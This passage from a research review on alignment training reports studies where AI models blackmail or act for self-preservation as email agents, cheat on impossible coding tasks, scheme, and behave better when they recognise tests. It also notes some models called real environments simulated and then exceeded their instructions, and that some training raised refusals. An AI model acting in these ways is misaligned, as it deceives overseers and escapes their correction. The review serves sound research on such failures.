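|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data were much less like the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas similar to the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

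These results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The first set of examples contained good answers that Claude had written without special instructions. Claude already behaved well in 78% of tests, so it may have learned little from them. The better datasets contained answers that Claude would rarely have written without such instructions.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the training examples the same and changed only the reasons given for them. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the assistant's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion,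 and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted either value, so the documents determined which one carried over to new subjects.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on the email agent's dilemma, using documents that explained why a model shouldn't put its own survival first. Documents and chat examples together cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. A version of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from examples that reason explicitly about written rules, left rates of 48% and 14%. But with enough of these examples, Qwen3's rate also came close to zero. The main advantage of the documents may be that the model needs fewer examples, which would help where examples are scarce.

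They also tested whether explaining five rules works better than dividing them into more detailed ones. After training on the five rules alone, Qwen2.5 misused them to justify harm in 20% of cases. Using more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the five rules reduced it to 2%. This supports Anthropic's hope that explained principles generalise better, at least for this kind of failure.

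A model can also write its own training dilemmas. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6 27B a document of principles and had it write 14,274 prompts, along with criteria for judging the answers. After the model was trained on these single-turn conversations, its average rate of misbehaviour as an email agent fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A version of deliberative alignment with simpler prompts reached 11.6%. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests that involve tools, the harm score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8.

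The email results may overstate how well principles carry over, because both sets of models were already familiar with the principle being tested, even though the situation was new to them. The email test is about self-preservation. Li and colleagues wrote their document about that topic, and the document used by Zhang and colleagues builds on it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares two models the size of o4-mini, one trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and the other on documents about AIs that choose badly. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but neither was consistently better in chat and agent tests.

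Differences in method may explain why the results seem to conflict. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, while Li and colleagues found that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AIs instead of explaining the model's own principles. Documents may influence what a model learns from later examples without changing its behaviour much on their own.

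### Rewarding traits instead of situations

OpenAI got better results by rewarding general traits. In the study of beneficial traits mentioned earlier, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

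Another version trained only on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. The two datasets had identical prompt coverage and differed only in what the judgments rewarded.

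More refusals explain only part of the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday prompts, up from 1.5%. On prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

The gain was smaller on realistic prompts. It averaged 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 tests that used data from real ChatGPT use, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the difference could be because the model detected artificial tests, although the baseline model may also have had less room to improve on ordinary prompts.

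### Keeping good behaviour with little alignment data

Training for a new skill can damage behaviour in situations that the new data don't cover. In 2025, researchers compared seven ways of preventing this when only a small set of examples of good behaviour is available. In one experiment, they trained Gemma 2 2B to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some training examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation, but users never proposed a wrong one. The model improved at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even when it had shown that it could give the correct one. This sycophancy spread to questions about capital cities and medicine, though less strongly than to other mathematics.

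The researchers tried to prevent it with examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3 8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond medicine.

Simply mixing the good examples into the training data was not enough. The model learned those examples without behaving well more generally. Giving them enough weight to prevent the damage made the model worse at the new task. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off:

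loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the original model on the alignment prompts

Mixing trains the model to reproduce one particular answer to each prompt, while the penalty keeps the probabilities of all its possible answers close to what they were. The penalty also did better than more sophisticated methods, such as constraining the model's internal representations or removing the part of each update that would affect the good examples. Every method involved a trade-off between learning the new task and staying aligned.

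The general examples came from a preference dataset, and some of the chosen answers were better than the rejected ones but still not very good. This may make the comparison unfair to mixing, which trains the model to copy those answers, while the penalty uses only the prompts. Results in the sycophancy experiment also varied a lot between runs.

The subject of the good examples also mattered. Only corrections of mistakes about common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. In a simpler experiment with artificial categories, adding one example word from a second category protected little beyond that word, but adding five words from that category also improved accuracy in categories that the added data left out. A few varied examples can therefore help beyond their own category, but they help less reliably on distant subjects.

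### The case for broader scenarios

If models fail in situations far from their training, developers can try training them on more kinds of situation. They can add new kinds of decision, such as whether to evade human control, or put familiar decisions in new contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety helps. When they added tools and more complex system prompts to chat training without changing the users' requests, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, even though the tools were never useful.

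Training on invented scenarios may teach a model to recognise tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it mentioned being tested much more often than Sonnet 4 did. Alexa Pan argues that training on scenarios resembling the tests probably caused this awareness, which made the model look better behaved than it was.

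Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's finding that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training. When researchers suppressed this recognition with activation steering, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so some of its improvement in alignment was probably real. The FAR.AI talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, where deliberative alignment cut scheming in o3 and o4-mini about thirtyfold while the models became more aware of their situation.

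This does not show that every invented scenario has the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the artificial dilemmas. The objection is strong against scenarios that copy a test, but much weaker against data that look like ordinary conversation, such as advice to users. Test recognition may also increase for other reasons, since Astra mentioned tests 9.6% of the time in the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

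A model can also mistake a real emergency for a test, and might then behave badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt. The UK institute found that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

A second objection is that nobody can list in advance all the ways in which situations differ. Suppose n training cases vary independently along d dimensions. The chance that a new case from the same source lies within the range of the examples on every dimension is

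((n − 1) / (n + 1))ᵈ

With 1,000 examples and independent dimensions, the chance that a new prompt falls within the examples' range on every dimension is 99.8% for one dimension, 98% for ten and only 13.5% for 1,000. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so almost every prompt falls outside that range on at least one of them. Most of those differences don't matter, and adding varied examples at random may not cover the few that do.

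Zhang and colleagues partly address this by having a model write dilemmas in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the agent has permission. A pair that differs in permission teaches the model being trained that permission matters and that the other details don't. But the model writing the pairs still has to identify the decisive fact.

Rewarding traits avoids the need for a list if good behaviour in different situations comes from the same underlying traits. The evidence that it does is limited. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another. Developers may also discover some important dimensions only when a model fails in use, as OpenAI did before it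 built the honeypot test.

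## How much does collecting targeted preference data help?

When a developer knows that a model behaves badly on some kind of prompt, the obvious remedy is to collect preference comparisons for it. This worked well for Llama 3.1 70B in experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues. After training on pairs in all 12 European languages, the model gave harmful help 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.1% after training on English pairs alone. But the researchers knew which languages to add, and language models wrote all the data. A developer who wants human judgments on rare kinds of prompt can't afford to label everything and may not know which kinds are missing.

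### Choosing what to label

A developer who picks prompts at random has to label about a million to get 100 comparisons from a slice that makes up 0.01% of prompts. At a dollar each, that costs $1 million, compared with $100 for a developer who can select prompts from the slice directly. Active learning is meant to reduce the cost by using the current model to choose what people label.

*CoAct* (2026) describes two common measures of uncertainty. One is entropy, which is high when a language model spreads its probability over many answers to a prompt. The other is how close the preference predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula is to 50%. The prediction is close to 50% when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a human label for such a pair seems likely to be informative. Some methods select prompts by entropy and then select pairs of answers by predicted preference.

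But a reward model may predict 50% either because judges really are split, in which case one more label changes little, or because it has been trained on too few similar comparisons. Disagreement between several reward models can help to tell these cases apart. If four models each give two answers the same score, they agree that the answers are about equally good. If the score gaps are instead +3, +2, −2 and −3, the average gap is still 0, but the models disagree about which answer is better, so a label is more useful.

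*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this, which trains several small scoring components on top of one language model. The average of their scores is the reward, r, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty, u. Each answer then has a range of plausible scores:

r − β × u to r + β × u

The constant β sets the width of each answer's range. If two answers' ranges don't overlap, the reward model's ranking of them counts as confident.

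However, disagreement among scoring components often fails to single out unfamiliar topics. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten components on the same data, and they disagreed substantially even on ordinary test answers. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), standard ensembles gave similar uncertainty estimates for familiar and unfamiliar domains. One likely reason is that components built on one language model share its internal representations. If that model represents organ pipes much like household objects, all the components will treat them like household objects.

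Choosing prompts by their distance from existing data avoids this dependence on scores. A developer can label the prompt farthest from the dataset, add it, recalculate the distances and repeat, which spreads the labels over different areas. This can find a topic on which the reward model is wrongly confident. It will also select prompts that are nonsense or contain typing errors, and the embeddings used to measure distance are still least reliable in rare languages.

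### Does active selection beat random selection?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant benefit from choosing comparisons on which reward models disagreed, probably because disagreement was only weakly related to error. Some newer methods do better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements in reward model accuracy over earlier methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also produced better reward models and language models than fixed rules for pairing answers. However, it selects answers to prompts the developer already has, so it can't find a missing topic. The paper leaves prompt selection, and datasets for expert subjects and low-resource languages, to future work.

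The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on answers that the models wrote during training, and compared random selection with selection based on uncertainty. Uncertainty-based selection gave no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help prevent occasional collapses in the weakest model, Gemma 2B. Under random selection with two of the judges, that model's general benchmark scores fell by about 10 to 12 points on average.

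The method Oh and colleagues tested is only one version of active selection. It picked prompts with high entropy but then chose the pairs with the widest gaps in score, so they didn't test labelling the pairs a model is least sure about. They also didn't test selection by distance or diversity.

Their results also don't show that random selection covers rare topics well, because the experiments used general datasets and measured average performance. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none from a topic that makes up 0.01% of the data, and average performance would hardly change whether or not it included any.

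### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combined machine labels with a small number of human ones. The procedure starts with a set of prompts, each with two answers:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, following written principles and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A large positive gap means that the label fits a strong pattern in the data. A negative gap means that it contradicts what the reward model learned from the other labels.
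4. The developer sorts the pairs by gap and finds two bends in the resulting curve, the "elbow" and the "knee". Labels before the elbow are probably right, and those after the knee are much less reliable.
5. If a gap is more negative than the elbow's gap is positive, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. People label a batch of pairs starting from that point.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on machine labels with high positive gaps. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat.

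Finally, the last reward model labels the full dataset, which the developer uses for DPO.

With human labels for a targeted 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to the reward model's 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs brought only marginal gains.

The saving also held for the language models. On HH-RLHF, a model trained with RLTHF beat the supervised starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained with randomly placed human labels and 55.7% for one trained with human labels throughout. Xu and colleagues think RLTHF did better than full human labelling because it filters out noisy judgments. But a correct judgment on a rare topic can look like noise if it goes against the usual pattern.

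### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose GPT-4o chooses the tidier answer in ten pairs about sanding organ pipes, although the other answer warns about lead. If tidy answers usually win elsewhere, the reward model will agree strongly with all ten labels, and nobody will check them unless they fall in RLTHF's spot check of the most trusted pairs, which covers less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, half of them before the elbow, a check of 100 has a 2% chance of including one of the ten. A single disagreement wouldn't matter anyway, because the check is for low agreement overall.

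RLTHF could even introduce an error. If GPT-4o correctly preferred the warning, but warnings usually lost in other comparisons, the gap could be negative enough for RLTHF to reverse the label automatically. Xu and colleagues tested average performance, so their results don't show how often either problem occurs on rare topics.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives an example from image recognition. A classifier trained without images of white dogs may classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence, so checking only the images it is uncertain about won't reveal the mistake. The paper instead uses a bandit algorithm to divide a labelling budget between unexplored parts of the data and parts where people have already found errors.

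The same weakness affects systems that get a second judgment only when the first is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends comparisons to a stronger judge when the reward model's uncertainty is high, which saves money but leaves the reward model's high-confidence errors uncorrected.

Using models from different developers can help, since they may make different mistakes. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3 8B wrote three different programs with the same error, so it appeared certain, but other models often didn't share such errors. The advantage is smaller when the models were trained on similar data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging related judges doesn't remove the errors they share.

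In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those that the vote got wrong. A developer could therefore use disagreement between models to choose which questions to send to a lawyer. That might mean sending many questions, because one model out of 15 will often disagree even when the majority is right.

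A more direct safeguard is to label a few comparisons in every known slice, however confident the reward model seems. Even 20 per slice can expose a serious problem. A reward model with 90% accuracy gets at least 16 of the 20 right 96% of the time, while one that guesses does so less than 1% of the time. This won't catch problems in slices nobody has identified.

### Translated data

Translating English data is often the cheapest way to train a model in another language. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in Hindi with a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared Google's translation service with Llama 3.1 405B, which they instructed to leave code, web addresses and formulas unchanged. Another model graded each translation on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format,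 and they kept only those with full marks. A second filter checked whether each answer still fitted its prompt.

The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 English examples plus different amounts of Hindi.

| Added Hindi data | Open questions (1–5) | Mathematics | Following instructions | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 40,000 filtered, Llama | 4.29 | 40.8% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
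| 200,000 unfiltered, Llama | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |
| 40,000 filtered, Google | 4.24 | 37.5% | 44.7% | 4.37 |
| 200,000 unfiltered, Google | 4.05 | 44.5% | 46.6% | 4.55 |

With Llama's translations, 40,000 filtered examples did better than 200,000 unfiltered ones on three of the four tests. With Google's, the larger set did better on three, so quality didn't consistently matter more than quantity. Most of the benefit came from the first examples added. 20,000 of Llama's filtered translations raised the mathematics score from 30.1% to 38.7%.

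This data consisted of examples to copy rather than preference comparisons. When Paul and colleagues added DPO on English and translated Hindi preference data, the model trained on the unfiltered Llama data, which was about twice as large as the filtered set, did slightly better on three of the four tests. The differences were small, and the conversation test had only 40 prompts. Filtering looks like a good way to save computing time, but the study doesn't show that it makes a better model.

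English data remained useful too. The model scored 34.7% in mathematics with 40,000 Hindi examples alone, compared with 40.8% with both Hindi and English. None of the tests measured refusal, although harmful requests made up about 5% of the training data. The researchers had to translate these requests with Google because language models often refuse to translate them.

### Synthetic data

A language model can also write new examples, but it may be least able to do so in the languages that need them most. *UPDESH* (2025) used a model to generate training data for 13 Indian languages, and the model often wrote Bengali when asked to translate into Assamese, a related language with a similar script.

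*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) combines synthetic and translated data in a dataset of 386,661 samples in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. The dataset is for training a guard model, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, so the samples are labelled texts rather than comparisons between answers.

A language model first identified English examples tied to a particular culture. Another rewrote them in English for the target culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals. Google then translated the results. To catch errors, the researchers translated each text back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed.

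On eight tests, an earlier English-trained guard model had an average F1 score of 64.2 out of 100. Training on translated data gave 81.7, cultural rewriting raised this to 82.8, and further jailbreak examples and quality filtering brought it to 84.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any training data in the target languages.

The small gain from cultural rewriting may be partly due to how the pipeline filters examples. After each example was rewritten, four models voted on whether it was harmful, and Joshi and colleagues kept it only if the result matched the original label. This removes mistakes, but it also removes any example whose harmfulness really differs between cultures. They acknowledge that they may miss culture-specific harms. They produced the data without human input and reviewed a small subset by hand.

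Local data can add what this process leaves out. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore trained on categories of harm specific to the country and on text mixed with Singlish, the local variety of English. Its developers found that simple translations of training data made it worse. Neither Paul and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues compared their data with an equal amount from native speakers, so the value of native data in those languages is uncertain.

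### Languages left out of the new data

Krasnodębska and colleagues give the clearest evidence on whether preference data in some languages improve behaviour in others. After they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on six high-resource languages, it gave harmful help on 0.1% of requests in Polish and 11.1% in Slovenian, two languages absent from the data. Adding preference pairs in all the missing languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.5%, while Polish had almost no room to improve. A developer should therefore test a model in a language before paying for data in it.

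They also left out English while keeping the other 11 languages. The rate of harmful help rose from 0% to 2.4% in English and from 0.6% to 8.3% in Polish, even though the Polish pairs were still in the data. The Polish increase may be an accident of one training run, but it is a reason to recheck the other languages after changing the mix.

The 12-language dataset had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so its size may explain part of its advantage. A fairer test would spread the same 2,889 pairs over all 12 languages, with about 240 in each. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smaller model did slightly worse with the larger dataset, at 3.5% against 2.5%. The same process generated the training and test requests, so the experiment tests new languages but not new kinds of harm.

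Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages. On prompts from their own 17-language test set, the average F1 score rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with 12. These averages include the training languages, so they are a weak measure of transfer. The languages left out of the training data, such as Danish and Finnish, also have far more text available than Yoruba or Igala.

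The other training experiments in this section mostly tested models on the same languages or kinds of prompt used in training. Their results therefore show more clearly how to improve behaviour on targeted topics or languages than what happens on other rare ones.

### Collecting human judgments

Three public projects found participants in very different ways. PRISM recruited its 1,500 participants from 75 countries through a survey platform (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Community Alignment hired annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The French government built a public website (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

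| | PRISM | Community Alignment | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | No accounts, so unknown |
| Judgments | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons | Over 250,000 votes |
| Languages | 99% English | 66% not English | 89% French |
| Where people came from | 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Mostly French-speaking public |

PRISM participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then rated answers from up to four models at a time. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial subject. This gives good coverage of moral and political disagreement, though the sample leans towards white and Western participants. The models had to answer in under 50 words, so PRISM contains little evidence about long explanations.

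Two years later, 530 of these people returned to compare models in conversation. They preferred versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on PRISM to the original, but those versions were also more sycophantic. Collecting more comparisons can therefore strengthen a fault that people reward in the short term. One topic in the experiment was emotional wellbeing, which wasn't one of PRISM's set themes, although people may have raised it in PRISM's open conversations.

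Community Alignment adds substantial data in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each person made several judgments, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to see where people disagree. None of its languages is nearly as rare as Igala.

Visitors to compar:IA type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote. By February 2026 they had written over 600,000 prompts. Schools and universities use the site heavily, which may explain why science and education account for 32% of its topic labels, compared with 3% for health. The site had only 384 prompts in Arabic, though France has many Arabic speakers. Some models' licences forbid developers from training on their answers, so part of the data is useful only for research and testing.

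### Better judgments need different answers

More annotators won't help if all the answers they see have the same fault. For example, if neither of two answers about organ pipes warns about lead, choosing between them can't teach a model to include that warning.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem with values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers selected to express different values, then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained one that leaned towards traditional values.

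They solved much of this by asking a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. When they repeated preference training on PRISM's prompts with these more varied answers, the fine-tuned models learned to favour a chosen set of values. These models beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to 50% for models trained on the usual answers. An LLM judge made the choices in this experiment, so it shows what a model can learn from varied answers rather than what people would have chosen.

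The same approach could work for refusal or honesty. A developer might request one answer that warns about lead, one that doesn't, and a refusal. But someone has to know enough about the topic to see which differences matter.

### Giving rare comparisons more weight

A developer who has 100 comparisons on a rare topic and 9,900 others can oversample the rare ones. Repeating them ten times raises their share of the training data from 1% to 9.2%. Errors on the topic then count for more in training, but the sampling error is still that of 100 comparisons, and the model may memorise their quirks. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, repeating human labels four times worked better than using them once or eight times. Those labels were scarce but didn't belong to a rare slice, so the best number of repeats for a rare topic could be different.

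Group-robust training adjusts the weights automatically. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while this method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

L₁ is the average loss on the first group's comparisons, and k is the number of groups. During training, groups with higher losses get more weight.

Suppose 99% of comparisons are about everyday topics, where 70% of judges prefer an answer without a warning. The other 1% are about old paint and organ pipes, where only 30% do. If the reward model can't distinguish these groups, it must make the same prediction for both.

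| Training goal | Predicted preference for no warning | Everyday loss | Rare-topic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 69.6% | 0.611 | 0.942 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Group-robust training reduces the loss on the rare topic by about a quarter but raises the loss on everyday topics by 13%. The model no longer pushes against warnings about lead, but it also no longer gives anyone useful guidance. If it learned to distinguish the groups, both losses could be 0.611, so a better representation of the topic would help more than any choice of weights.

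*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adds the group's identity to the model's input. It reports much better results than ordinary training for the worst-performing groups, and smaller differences in loss between groups.

The method still needs a list of groups, so it can't protect a topic that nobody has labelled. It can also focus on the wrong group. If judges in a group are evenly split, the loss for that group can't fall below 0.693, however much data the model sees. Training could keep giving that group extra weight at the expense of groups where the model could improve.

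### Who judges, and on what terms

For some slices, the main limit is finding a qualified annotator, such as an Igala speaker who also knows pharmacology. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the value of a comparison depends on the annotator as well as the answers. A developer could instead have a pharmacist check the facts and ordinary Igala speakers judge whether the answer is clear.

One annotator can't represent a community either. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, people differed widely in the values they preferred. If 60% of a community prefers one of two answers, a single annotator will choose the less popular answer 40% of the time, and a majority of 11 annotators will still choose it 25% of the time. Keeping the individual judgments lets a developer see the split. On matters of taste, such as how formally to address an older person, the model can then ask users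 what they prefer or adapt to them. Voting is a poor way to settle factual questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Pay affects who takes part. Community Alignment paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour for the same work, depending on their country and education. Kirk and colleagues paid returning participants £12 an hour. compar:IA pays nothing, which helps it reach a large public cheaply, but volunteers are unlikely to spend hours comparing answers on a subject they don't care about. For harmful requests, annotators may also have to read disturbing material, a problem that synthetic data largely avoid.

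Consent is harder to handle when the community is small. Kirk and colleagues asked people to agree both to the new study and to the linking of their old and new answers. compar:IA users tick a box allowing reuse of their data, and its software then removes any conversation in which it finds personal information, about 5% of the total. That rule is sensible for French, but in a language with a few thousand speakers, neighbours might recognise someone from an account of a family dispute even without a name. A filter strict enough to prevent this could remove many of the conversations about health and relationships that the dataset most needs.
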